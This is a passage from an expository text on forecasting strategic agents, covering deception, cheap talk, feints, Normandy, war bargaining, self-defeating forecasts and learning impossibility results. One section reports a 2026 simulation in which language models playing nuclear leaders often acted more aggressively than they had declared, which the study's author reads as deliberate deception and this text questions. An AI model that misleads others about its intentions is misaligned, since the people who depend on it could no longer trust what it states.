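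A cautious defender can allow for an attacker who misjudges how often A is guarded. Guarding A 70% of the time raises the defender's expected loss from an attack on B only from 1.22 to 1.40, and the attacker still chooses B unless he underestimates that probability by more than ten percentage points. Later programs also used models such as quantal response to predict attackers' choices.

Such a system is difficult to evaluate because attacks are so rare that an airport would expect none in most years, whether or not it randomised its patrols. In simulations, Tambe's group found that the program's schedules did better than simpler random ones, but the researchers had chosen the simulated attackers' payoffs and habits. The results show that the program solves the game in the model, but not that the model describes real attackers.

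The US Coast Guard used a related program to schedule patrols in Boston harbour from 2011, and asked a team of its own experts to judge the port from an attacker's point of view. They thought the patrols were a better deterrent than before. Their opinion is some evidence that the schedule had become harder to predict, which the Coast Guard could also check from its patrol records. There are too few attacks to test the forecast of where an attacker would strike.

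## Deception and private information

A penalty kicker who randomises stays unpredictable without telling the goalkeeper anything false. Other agents try to control what information the forecaster gets. An army can hide a fact by covering its tanks with nets, send a false message by having a double agent report that they are somewhere else, or suggest a false plan by driving some of them down the wrong road in daylight.

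All three kinds of deception rely on *private information*, which is what one player knows about its own payoffs, means or plans that the others do not. But a rational opponent knows that the agent has reasons to mislead, which limits how much each kind can achieve.

### Silence as evidence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which agents can withhold facts but not falsify them from models in which they can say anything.

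Agents that can withhold private information but can't falsify it have surprisingly little ability to hide it. Suppose a third of firms have three-star safety ratings, a third have two and a third have one. Each can publish its certificate or stay silent, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. The three-star firms publish. Customers then expect an average of 1.5 stars from a silent firm, so the two-star firms publish too, and customers can infer that any firm still silent has one star. A forecaster can therefore learn almost everything even if no firm is honest by nature.

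Others can draw conclusions from a firm's failure to publish a certificate only if everyone knows that the firm has one and publishing it does no harm. Armies can rarely reveal private information without harming themselves. General Kenney could have proved to the Japanese that his aircraft had a new way of bombing ships, but they might then have kept the convoy in port. The Japanese could learn nothing from his silence, because a commander with no new technique would also have been silent.

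### Messages that cost nothing

Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* when agents can say anything and lying carries no penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a quantity and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the quantity lies in.

For example, a local commander knows what share of the army's reserve his sector needs. Headquarters knows only that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Headquarters wants to send the share he needs, but the commander wants that share plus a bias *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the share sent and the share that side wants.

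If the commander asked for an exact figure, he would add his bias and headquarters would subtract it, so he would add more. A vaguer message can survive. Suppose he says "small" if his need is below some boundary *a* and "large" if it is above. Headquarters sends the middle of the interval, which is *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. A commander whose need is exactly *a* wants *a* + *b*, and he must be equally far from both amounts:

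(*a* + *b*) − *a*/2 = (1 + *a*)/2 − (*a* + *b*),

which gives

*a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary between "small" and "large" is 0.3, and headquarters sends 15% of the reserve for "small" and 65% for "large". A commander who needs 20% would like 30%. He truthfully reports "small" because 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is. The message reduces headquarters' typical error from 29 percentage points to 18.

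At a bias of 1/4 the boundary reaches zero. Every commander would then say "large", so headquarters learns nothing and sends half the reserve whatever it hears. More than two messages are possible when interests are closer. Each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one before, so *N* messages can work only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, and with no bias the commander can simply state his need. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

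A forecaster can't assume that talk will be informative whenever it could be, because there is always another equilibrium in which headquarters ignores what the commander says and he has no reason to choose his words carefully.

In a zero-sum game, the players' interests don't overlap, so cheap talk between rational players conveys nothing. If saying "Calais" drew defenders to Calais, every attacker bound for Normandy would say it, and the defenders would notice and start ignoring it.

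### Signals that a pretender would not pay for

A message can be credible between opponents if the sender would lose more by lying than they would gain. Suppose a reliable machine has a 10% chance of breaking down in its first year, an unreliable one has a 60% chance, and a repair costs £100. A one-year guarantee then costs the maker of the reliable machine £10 on average and the maker of the unreliable one £60. If customers pay £40 more for a machine they believe to be reliable, only the first maker gains by offering the guarantee, so customers can treat it as evidence that the machine is reliable.

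The expense alone doesn't make the guarantee credible. If customers would pay £70 more, both makers would offer it, so it would no longer distinguish them. To interpret an expensive gesture, such as a mobilisation, a forecaster therefore has to estimate what a bluffer would have gained from it.

### Feints

A feint also weakens the side that makes it, because troops sent to the wrong place can't fight at the right one. A pretender will still send this signal, at least sometimes, and Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, worked out when it is worthwhile.

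In the simplest version of the model, an attacker divides a force between two places, only one of which matters. The defender doesn't know which, but receives a report, which may be wrong, of where the larger part of the force is heading. The defender then divides an equal force between the two places, and the attacker's payoff is the difference between the two sides' shares at the real target.

The defender can't ignore the report, because the attacker would then send everything to the real target and the report would become useful. But the attacker can't use a large decoy every time either, because the defender would learn to assume the opposite of what was reported.

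The attacker's equilibrium strategy depends on how reliable the report is. If it is unreliable, the attacker always diverts a small part of the force and sends the rest to the real target. If it is reliable, a small diversion would fool nobody, so the attacker randomises between attacking with the whole force and using more than half of it as a decoy.

In the extreme case, the report almost always correctly identifies the larger part of the attacker's force, and the defender sends three quarters of his own force to the location it indicates. An all-out attack then gives the attacker 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A feint puts just under half of the attacker's force at the real target against a quarter of the defender's. This gives the attacker almost exactly the same result, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so he is willing to do either.

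How often the attacker feints depends on how much the defender dislikes leaving a place thinly held. If the value of a defence is the square root of the share of troops there, the attacker feints 37% of the time. A prediction that the target is where the larger force is going will then be right 63% of the time. The defender knows this but is still worse off whenever the attacker feints, because trusting the report of where the larger force is going is right more often than not.

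Better reconnaissance doesn't always help the defender. The attacker's payoff is 0.5 when the report is useless, and falls to zero when the probability that the report identifies the real target equals the share of the force sent there. As the report becomes more accurate than that, the payoff rises again towards 0.25, because the attacker gives up less by using a decoy when it can be sure that the defender will see it.

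### Naive players

Lies that take few resources can also work if some players are not fully strategic. Vincent Crawford showed this in "Lying for Strategic Advantage" (2003), whose main example is the Allied deception before Normandy. As Hendricks and McAfee describe his model, the presence of naive players lets a sophisticated sender sometimes fool even a sophisticated receiver.

As a simplified example, suppose 60% of attackers naively announce their real target and the other 40% are sophisticated. If the sophisticated attackers always lie, an announcement is still true 60% of the time, so a rational defender who can't tell the two types apart should believe it. The sophisticated attackers lie because this makes their lies succeed. If only 30% of attackers were naive, liars would soon outnumber them, the defender would stop believing announcements, and announcements would again be uninformative.

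The naive players might be the defenders instead. If 70% of defenders believe whatever they hear, every sophisticated attacker lies. A sophisticated defender can then do the opposite of what the message suggests, so only naive defenders lose. In either case, a forecaster needs to know the mix of naive and sophisticated players.

### Normandy

By 1944 the Germans expected an invasion across the Channel and could work out from a map roughly where it might come. The Allies needed suitable beaches, a usable port nearby and fighter cover from England. The two most natural places were the Pas de Calais and Normandy. Calais was closer to England, so each ship could make more trips, and it was closer to Germany. The German defences were also strongest there, which gave the Allies a reason to land elsewhere.

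The Germans would have learned more from an accurate count of ships. The Allies had so few landing craft that they postponed a landing in southern France from June to August. A planner who knew this would have doubted that the Allies could land one army in Normandy and another, just as large, at Calais a few weeks later.

The Allies designed the deception, Operation Fortitude, to make a second landing look possible. They invented a "U.S. 1st Army Group" under General George Patton and gave it plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. They also generated heavy radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, and double agents confirmed the story. German intelligence overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain by about half or more.

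Supporters of planning against an enemy's capabilities trusted them as a guide because tanks are hard to hide, but the Allies' false army at Dover showed that an enemy can easily fake them. It added an option the Allies did not have to the Germans' list of what the Allies could do. A careful planner who prepared for everything on that list would have kept troops at Calais.

The Allies only partly concealed their plan to land in Normandy. Hitler suspected it in the spring, and the Germans reinforced the area in May. The deception mattered more after the landings of 6 June. According to Hendricks and McAfee, the German high command then believed that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would still come at Calais. Nineteen German divisions stayed there. Allied codebreakers could confirm from German signals that the deception was working. They may also have warned Bradley at Avranches.

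The deception was only one reason the nineteen divisions stayed at Calais. Many were coastal units with little transport, Allied bombing had cut the bridges they would have needed, and the Germans wanted to protect the launching sites for their flying bombs. Some of these troops would probably have stayed even if the Germans had known the truth.

Hendricks and McAfee treat Normandy as a case where the defender's reports were poor, so that a small diversion was enough. This fits the ground forces well, because German aircraft could see little of southern England and the Allies' props and radio operators tied up few real soldiers. It fits the bombing less well. The Germans could see exactly where bombs fell, so a small diversion would not have convinced them. The model would predict a large one in that case, and the Allies did drop two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. We can't tell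 from a single invasion whether the Allies were also randomising, as the model requires when reports are good.

Crawford's explanation seems to fit the double agents better. A German officer reading their messages had to estimate what proportion of his spies were honest. If he thought most of them were, it was sensible to believe a typical report. In fact, British intelligence controlled essentially all of the German agents in Britain, so he could have reasoned soundly from a completely wrong estimate.

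### Whaley's cases

A forecaster cannot infer from one success how often deception works. The best-known attempt to find out is *Stratagem* (1969), in which the American researcher Barton Whaley collected more than 100 cases of surprise and deception in war between 1914 and 1968, with evidence on each side's plans, expectations and warnings.

Whaley argued that deception substantially increases an attacker's chance of surprise. Large operations nearly always leak, but a deceiver can make the leaks point to a second plausible target. In Whaley's cases, deceivers most often offered the victim two alternatives and tried to get him to pick the wrong one. Each extra alternative adds less, and leaves the victim unsure when the deceiver wants him to be "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

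Whaley also recommended putting one deception inside another. Before Normandy, one plan disguised the Allies' overall strategy, a second the cross-Channel attack and a third the details of the landing. If the Germans had seen through the first, the others could still have misled them about where and when the landing would happen.

However, his sample is a poor guide to how often deception produces surprise. Only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, which is a good way to find deceptions but not to measure their effect.

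Suppose that deception occurred in half of 100 battles with surprise and half of 100 without, and made no difference. A researcher who searches the first group more thoroughly might find 45 of its 50 deceptions but only 15 of the 50 in the second. Surprise would then seem to have followed deception in 75% of the battles where deception was known (45 of 60), compared with a surprise rate of 39% in the other battles (55 of 140).

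Whaley acknowledged that his sampling did not allow exact statements about battles in general, but his impression was that most attackers since 1914 had planned for only one objective. If so, a forecaster should not assume deception everywhere, since most of the signs will usually point to the real target. Whaley finished before Britain and the United States began to open their files on wartime deception, so he may have missed some cases, particularly failed deceptions that the intended victims never noticed.

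### Why wars are hard to forecast

Private information may also explain why wars are hard to predict from the visible strength of the two sides. The argument starts from a question James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which is why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, so two rational states that agree on these numbers should settle.

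They may fail to settle if one number is private. Suppose B's cost of war is either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. B will concede up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If A demands 70, B always accepts. If A demands 90, it gets 90 from a weak B and a war worth 50 from a tough one. When A thinks B is weak with probability *w*, the larger demand is better if

90*w* + 50(1 − *w*) > 70,

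or *w* > 1/2. At *w* = 0.6, A demands 90, and there is a 40% chance of war.

A tough B would like to prove that it is tough, but its word is not enough, because a weak B would make the same claim. B could do so by mobilising, if that would be too great a burden for a weak B, or by revealing its war plans, though it would then lose the advantage they gave it. Fearon thought this combination of private information and a reason to misrepresent it was one of the main ways rational states end up at war.

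"War Is in the Error Term" (Erik Gartzke, 1999) explains what this means for forecasters. States can adjust their demands to anything both of them can see. If A's chance of winning fell to 50% and everyone knew it, A would demand 80 instead of 90, and the chance of war would still be 40%. A visible change in military strength therefore changes the terms of the deal but not the risk of war. Whether a given crisis ends in war depends on the fact hidden from A, which an outside observer usually can't see either. In a statistical model, such facts end up in the error term, the part of the outcome that the model's variables do not explain.

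This seems right about the last step to war, but it doesn't rule out every forecast. States without a dispute have nothing to bargain over, and an observer can often see which states have one. The observer may also be able to see how uncertain the two sides are. If A had learned from a recent war that B was probably tough, so that *w* fell to 0.4, A would demand only 70 and the observer could predict peace.

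Another objection, from Fearon's own article, is that states can go to war without any private information if one of them can't trust the other to keep a bargain. Suppose B can expect 50 from fighting today but expects to be so much weaker in five years that A could force it to accept 10. A may promise never to do so, but nothing will hold A to the promise once B is weak, so B may prefer to fight now. The cause of this war would be a shift in power that any observer might measure.

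The argument also depends on each state being a single agent that bears the losses from its wars. A's leader might value staying in office at 25 and think that fighting would keep him there. He would want at least 75 to stay at peace, which is more than a tough B would concede. A forecaster who knew about his political troubles could expect a war that would not be predicted from the military figures alone.

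### A simulated crisis

Historians rarely get a complete record of what a leader publicly declared and privately decided at each stage of a crisis, but a simulation can produce one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match what they had declared. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

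Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had said they would do 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 50% of the time. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. The table groups Claude's actions by their position on Payne's scale, where the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

| Claude's action | As declared | Milder than declared | More aggressive than declared |
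|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 200** | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| **200 to 500** | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| **Above 500** | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as deliberate deception, in which Claude built trust at low stakes and exploited it at high ones. That is hard to establish because, according to the detailed description of the game, players saw an opponent's declaration only on the next turn, when they could also see its action. A declaration therefore couldn't mislead anyone about the move it accompanied, though it could affect a player's reputation later.

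Accidents also complicate the record, because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen nuclear action with a more extreme one. Payne uses one game to show GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. On the decisive turn of that game, the model declared an expanded nuclear campaign and chose that action, but an accident turned it into all-out war. The mismatch between declaration and action on that turn was therefore accidental.

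No model in any game chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. A set forecast that allowed only the other 22 actions would have had a hit rate of 1 and scored about 0.27 on Selten's measure, though nobody is known to have made that forecast in advance.

The models' own forecasts often failed when a game had a deadline. In games against other models without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four, and its highest escalation level per game had a median of 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and the median was 900. In several of these games, its opponent had cited its record of restraint just before it escalated. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. Still, a player facing certain defeat on the last turn has little to gain from restraint,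 and an opponent could have worked that out from the rules without believing anything GPT-5.2 had declared.

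## Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

The sixth premise of a forecast from options is that neither the forecast nor a wish to escape the forecaster changes the agent's choice. An agent breaks this premise by planting false evidence. It can also break the premise without deceiving anyone, if it hears the forecast or works it out and then does something else.

Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later wrote the founding book of game theory with von Neumann, raised the problem in a 1928 study of economic forecasting. In his example, taken from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes flees London on a train to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent, and his enemy Moriarty follows in a special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him to get off at Canterbury, Holmes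 should stay on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain of reasoning.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the game in 1944, as a version of matching pennies with uneven stakes. They gave Moriarty a payoff of 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, because the chase then continues. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time, so Moriarty catches him 48% of the time. Both could publish these probabilities without doing worse. But Morgenstern's book was about forecasting the whole economy, where the forecaster announces one figure and thousands of people react to it.

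### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast can make itself false or true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the difference with two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. Drivers who believe a forecast of a traffic jam, for example, may avoid the road and leave it clear. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do. If depositors believe a forecast of a bank run, they will probably cause one by rushing to withdraw their money, even if the bank was sound.

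A forecast can have this effect without being published. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver realises that the agent expects him to crash, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

A forecaster who tries to allow for people's reactions seems to face the same endless chain as Holmes. Suppose people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout, because their own vote then matters less. If *F* is the published forecast, turnout is

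0.9 − 0.5*F*.

A forecast of 90% produces a turnout of 45%. Correcting the forecast changes turnout again. If the forecaster publishes 45%, turnout is 67.5%, and if the forecaster then publishes 67.5%, turnout is about 56%.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered this objection in 1954. The forecaster should look for a forecast that comes true *after* people have reacted to it, which means solving

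*F* = 0.9 − 0.5*F*.

The solution is 0.6. If the forecaster publishes 60%, then 60% of people vote.

In this example the corrections would eventually have reached 60%, but a correct forecast can exist even if the corrections never reach it. If turnout were 1 − *F*, a forecaster who started at 90% would alternate between 90% and 10% forever, yet a forecast of 50% would be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani made a related point in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who they thought had misunderstood their theorem. They accepted that the endless chain of corrections had first made correct public prediction seem impossible.

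A correct forecast of turnout exists whenever turnout changes smoothly with the forecast. Turnout can't be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of 100%, so if it never jumps as the forecast rises from zero to 100%, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

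Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving it exists. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how much they believe the forecast. If only half as many people react to the turnout forecast, turnout is 0.9 − 0.25*F*. The correct forecast is then 72%, and publishing 60% would produce a turnout of 75%.

Palacio-Vera models people who revise their expectations after each mistake. When many of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When all of them are trackers who believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one can't. In an extreme case, if the share of depositors who withdraw their money always equals the share they expect to withdraw, any public forecast comes true once they believe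 it. A forecaster who kept the forecast private would first have to find out what share the depositors expected.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions seem to defeat themselves. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of an economy with uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

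### When the reaction jumps

The argument from 1954 fails if people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold. Scriven gives the example of a two-candidate election in which some voters switch to the underdog as soon as they hear who is likely to win. Suppose one candidate has the support of 52% of voters, but 5% of the electorate will switch from her to her opponent if a forecast puts her above 50%. She gets 47% if the forecast is above 50% and 52% if it is 50% or lower, so no forecast comes true. If her initial support were 58%, a forecast of 53% would be correct, because she would still be above 50% after losing those voters.

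A jump at 50% is plausible in an election because the winner changes there. A jump is unavoidable with a single contrarian who has only two options. If he goes right whenever the forecast is "left" and left whenever it is "right", there is no forecast in between for him to fulfil.

The forecaster could instead announce a probability, such as a 70% chance of left. Scriven replies that the contrarian can falsify this too, by going left 30% of the time over a series of choices. Reversing the probabilities doesn't work against a forecast of 50%, so the contrarian then has to do something else, such as always going left. He can defeat every forecast only if how often he goes left changes abruptly at some point as the forecast probability varies.

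### Scriven's unpredictable agent

A forecaster can keep a forecast secret, and many people would say that the agent is then predictable after all. Scriven argued that secrecy isn't always enough, because an agent who knows what the forecaster knows can work out the forecast. He imagined a predictor facing an agent who wants above all to avoid prediction. His argument assumes three things about this avoider:

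- He can take any of his options and chooses rationally.
- Surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the difference between his best option and his worst.
- He knows all the information behind the forecast and has the means to work out what it implies before he must choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will go left. The avoider works this out and goes right, which makes the implication false. So information that is entirely true can't imply any forecast of what he will do. Scriven thought this was a deeper problem than having to keep a prediction secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

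Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that someone whose behaviour follows from physical laws can't do the opposite of a correct forecast. Somebody guesses aloud whether the subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds there is only one chance in 1,024 that none matched. Scriven admitted that defying an announced forecast was a fairly trivial feat. He also didn't think his argument refuted determinism, because it allows that the choice could be explained afterwards.

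The avoider could also choose at random among *n* options, which would give the predictor a one in *n* chance of being right. Working out the forecast and defying it removes that chance. The gain is the value of a surprise divided by *n*, so it matters a lot with two options and very little with twenty.

More options also help an avoider who randomises. In Scriven's example, a defender can concentrate its missiles around one city, where they have a 75% chance of stopping an attack. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defence works 37.5% of the time. If the attacker chooses at random among five, the defence works 15% of the time.

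The predictor can still succeed if the avoider is wrong about what the predictor knows. Scriven advised a predictor with a secret source of information to save it until there was a great deal to gain, since acting on the information might reveal the source. If one predictor forecasts left and another forecasts right, an avoider with only those two options can't prove both wrong.

### How much calculation each side needs

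In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough computing at the same time. To work out what the avoider will do, the predictor has to account for the avoider's attempt to repeat the predictor's calculation. The avoider then has to repeat that whole calculation, so the more computing either side does, the more the other needs to do.

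Suppose, for simplicity, that each side finishes only if it can do more steps of calculation than the other. A predictor with a million steps can then forecast an avoider with 900,000, who runs out of steps before learning the forecast. An avoider with 1.1 million steps defeats the same predictor, but only because the predictor never reaches a forecast and has to guess. A predictor with complete information and enough computing does not get the answer wrong in either case.

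For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing to forecast him, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough to escape. But Scriven needed a single pair in which the predictor has enough to forecast the avoider and the avoider has enough to escape the predictor. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe such a pair could exist, and treated Scriven's strange conclusion as evidence that it couldn't.

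Scriven could instead have assumed that the avoider has unlimited time. But if the avoider can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could too, and they would be the pair that Lewis and Richardson had rejected. So both would have to calculate for ever, which Lewis and Richardson didn't accept as possible even in principle.

This seems a good answer for secret forecasts, but it doesn't help a forecaster who publishes, since an avoider who can read the forecast doesn't need to compute anything. It also changes the question, because whether someone is predictable then depends partly on who is predicting them.

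### Learning to predict an opponent

Players who meet repeatedly could try to learn each other's habits instead of working out each other's reasoning. In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2007) explains why this is harder than learning about something that isn't also learning. Player A's actions depend on what A has learned about player B. B sees those actions and may change in response, so A's attempt to learn about B can alter B's behaviour.

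In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies that the others might use throughout the game, and updates them by the rules of probability. The players learn to predict each other with probability one if these initial beliefs give some weight, however small, to the strategies that the others are really using. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

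For example, suppose a player gives a 99% chance that her opponent is tossing a fair coin and a 1% chance that he is alternating between heads and tails, starting with heads. If he is alternating, each round's result is twice as likely under alternation as under a fair coin. After seven rounds she gives alternation a 56% chance, after ten rounds 91%, and after fourteen more than 99%.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this condition is very hard to meet in some games. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, illustrate his point with players who care only about the current round. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After seeing six heads and four tails, the matcher might estimate that probability at 58%. Her best response is then to show heads for certain, but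 a few rounds later it may be tails for certain.

She is therefore following a definite rule that depends on what has happened so far, and her opponent gave that rule no weight. She is wrong about him in the same way. The players could add such rules to the strategies they consider possible, but this would change their best responses too. Nachbar argued that it is hard to find a plausible set of beliefs that includes the best responses to it.

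### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Players with different beliefs, or with a learning method that nobody had thought of, might still do better. Foster and Young showed that in some games no method works. Their example is matching pennies, played once a day, with prizes that the loser buys for the winner.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a cola |
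| **A shows tails** | A buys B some crisps | B buys A a milkshake |

If the prize were always a dollar, and both players valued money in the same way, each could predict that the other would randomise fifty-fifty. But here, neither player knows how much the other likes ice cream or cola, and tastes never change. We assume for now that both care only about today's prize.

B has alternated between tails and heads for the first ten days, ending with heads. A therefore expects tails on day 11 and plans to show tails to match. If B is also good at predicting, she expects A's tails and shows heads, so A's forecast is wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players choose one side for certain, because matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other predicts this.

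A rational player randomises between heads and tails only if both have the same expected payoff. Suppose B values a cola at 2 and crisps at 1, and loses 1 whenever she has to buy something. If *p* is the probability she gives to heads from A, her expected payoff is 1 − 2*p* from showing heads and 3*p* − 1 from showing tails. These are equal only if *p* is exactly 0.4. If *p* is higher, she always shows tails, and if it is lower, she always shows heads. If she valued a cola at 2.01, *p* would have to be 0.3992…

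Nothing makes B's forecast equal that number. Each day has four possible results, so the first ten days have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. B's initial beliefs turn each history into one forecast for day 11, so she could make at most about a million different forecasts. For each forecast, given her other tastes, she would be indifferent at only one value of a cola. If the value she places on a cola could have been any number in some range, the chance that it is one of those million or so values is zero. The chance is still zero when every later day is included, because the possible histories can still be listed one by one.

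The argument works only if B's forecasts don't depend on her own tastes, since otherwise they might happen to fit those tastes exactly. Foster and Young ensure this by assuming that the players' tastes are independent, so B learns nothing about A from her own liking for cola. The same reasoning applies to A, so neither player ever mixes, and on any given day at least one of them is making a bad forecast.

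### The theorem

James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993, but only for players who ignore the future. Patient players are harder to deal with, because they might settle into a predictable pattern of conditional promises and threats, and because a player who is indifferent today has to weigh the whole future. Foster and Young's theorem covers them as well. It has the following conditions:

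- The original game is a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, and every equilibrium uses every option with positive probability.
- Before play begins, a small random amount changes each payoff once. The amounts are independent and can take any value in a narrow range. Players know the range and the probabilities, but each sees only their own payoffs.
- The players are perfectly rational and value future payoffs less than present ones, by any amount.
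- They learn only from the actions they observe.

A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero. If *pₜ* is the forecast for round *t*, and *qₜ* is the opponent's actual set of probabilities, this means that

(1/*T*) Σ |*pₜ* − *qₜ*|² → 0

as the number of rounds *T* grows. Bad forecasts are allowed, as long as they become rare. The theorem states that if the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

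The proof for matching pennies starts by supposing that both players learn to predict. Either can guarantee an average of about zero by tossing a coin, and their payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect much more than zero. If one of them were almost certain to show heads, the other would foresee it, win a penny, and toss a coin from then on, for a payoff noticeably above zero. So both must randomise for many rounds in a row. A player willing to do that must be indifferent between showing heads in all those rounds and showing tails in all of them. Foster and Young show that, with the other payoffs fixed, this holds for at most one value of a certain combination of the player's payoffs, which again has probability zero.

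A player who fails to learn may not lose much, because tossing a coin still guarantees an average close to zero. But the player can't form accurate expectations and act on them with perfect rationality. The result also depends on payoffs varying continuously. If they varied only in whole pennies, a player could be exactly indifferent by chance.

The theorem doesn't apply to games like the shopkeepers' pricing game, where each player can predict the other's low price from the start. Foster and Young extend it to any finite game whose payoffs receive normally distributed shocks, since large shocks could turn any game into one like matching pennies. But there they prove only that learning fails with some positive probability, which may be very small.

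### What an outside observer can still see

Foster and Young stress that the difficulty is for the players. An observer may still find stable patterns in their behaviour. In *fictitious play*, for instance, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as a forecast and chooses the best response to it. When both players follow this rule in matching pennies, their long-run frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium, although neither player intends to randomise. Similarly, in Harsanyi's purification, small private differences in payoffs produce regular frequencies.

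An observer who knew the payoffs and knew that both players used fictitious play could forecast nearly every coin, because each choice follows from the history of play except when the two options tie. The players themselves would keep expecting roughly fifty-fifty odds and would be badly wrong about the next move almost every time.

The players can also do better by being slightly less rational. In a later paper (2003), Foster and Young studied players who hold a hypothesis about their opponent, test it against recent play, and replace it when it fails. These players settle for options that are nearly the best. They spend almost all their time close to an equilibrium, and those for whom prediction matters learn to predict with only a small error.

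A small amount of imprecision helps because it removes the jump in the agent's response. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *r* that a contrarian will go left. His utility is 1 − *r* from going left, plus 0.2 because he prefers that road, and *r* from going right. If he is perfectly rational, he always goes left when *r* is below 0.6 and always goes right when it is above. At exactly 0.6 he is indifferent, so he has no reason to go left 60% of the time, as he would need to for the forecast to be correct.

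Now suppose he follows the quantal response rule, under which small differences in payoff only shift the odds. With a sensitivity of 10, he goes left with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−10(1.2 − 2*r*)]).

This falls smoothly as *r* rises, so the argument from 1954 applies again, and a forecast of about 58% comes true. A forecaster still can't predict which way he will go on a particular day, but can publish the correct odds.

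### Predictions that alter their own data

Computer programs now make many forecasts about people that affect what those people do. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proposed a general theory of such cases, which they called *performative prediction*. Forecasting is difficult in these cases because a program learns from past data, but using it changes the data that comes next.

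Suppose a lender charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. If the lender predicts a default probability of *f* for a group of borrowers, the actual probability is

0.1 + 0.5*f*.

A lender who starts with a forecast of 10% will see 15% of borrowers default. If the lender retrains the program on the new data, it will predict 15%, and 17.5% will default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining reaches such a model if people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If each extra point in the lender's forecast raised defaults by more than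 a point, retraining could raise the forecast to 100%.

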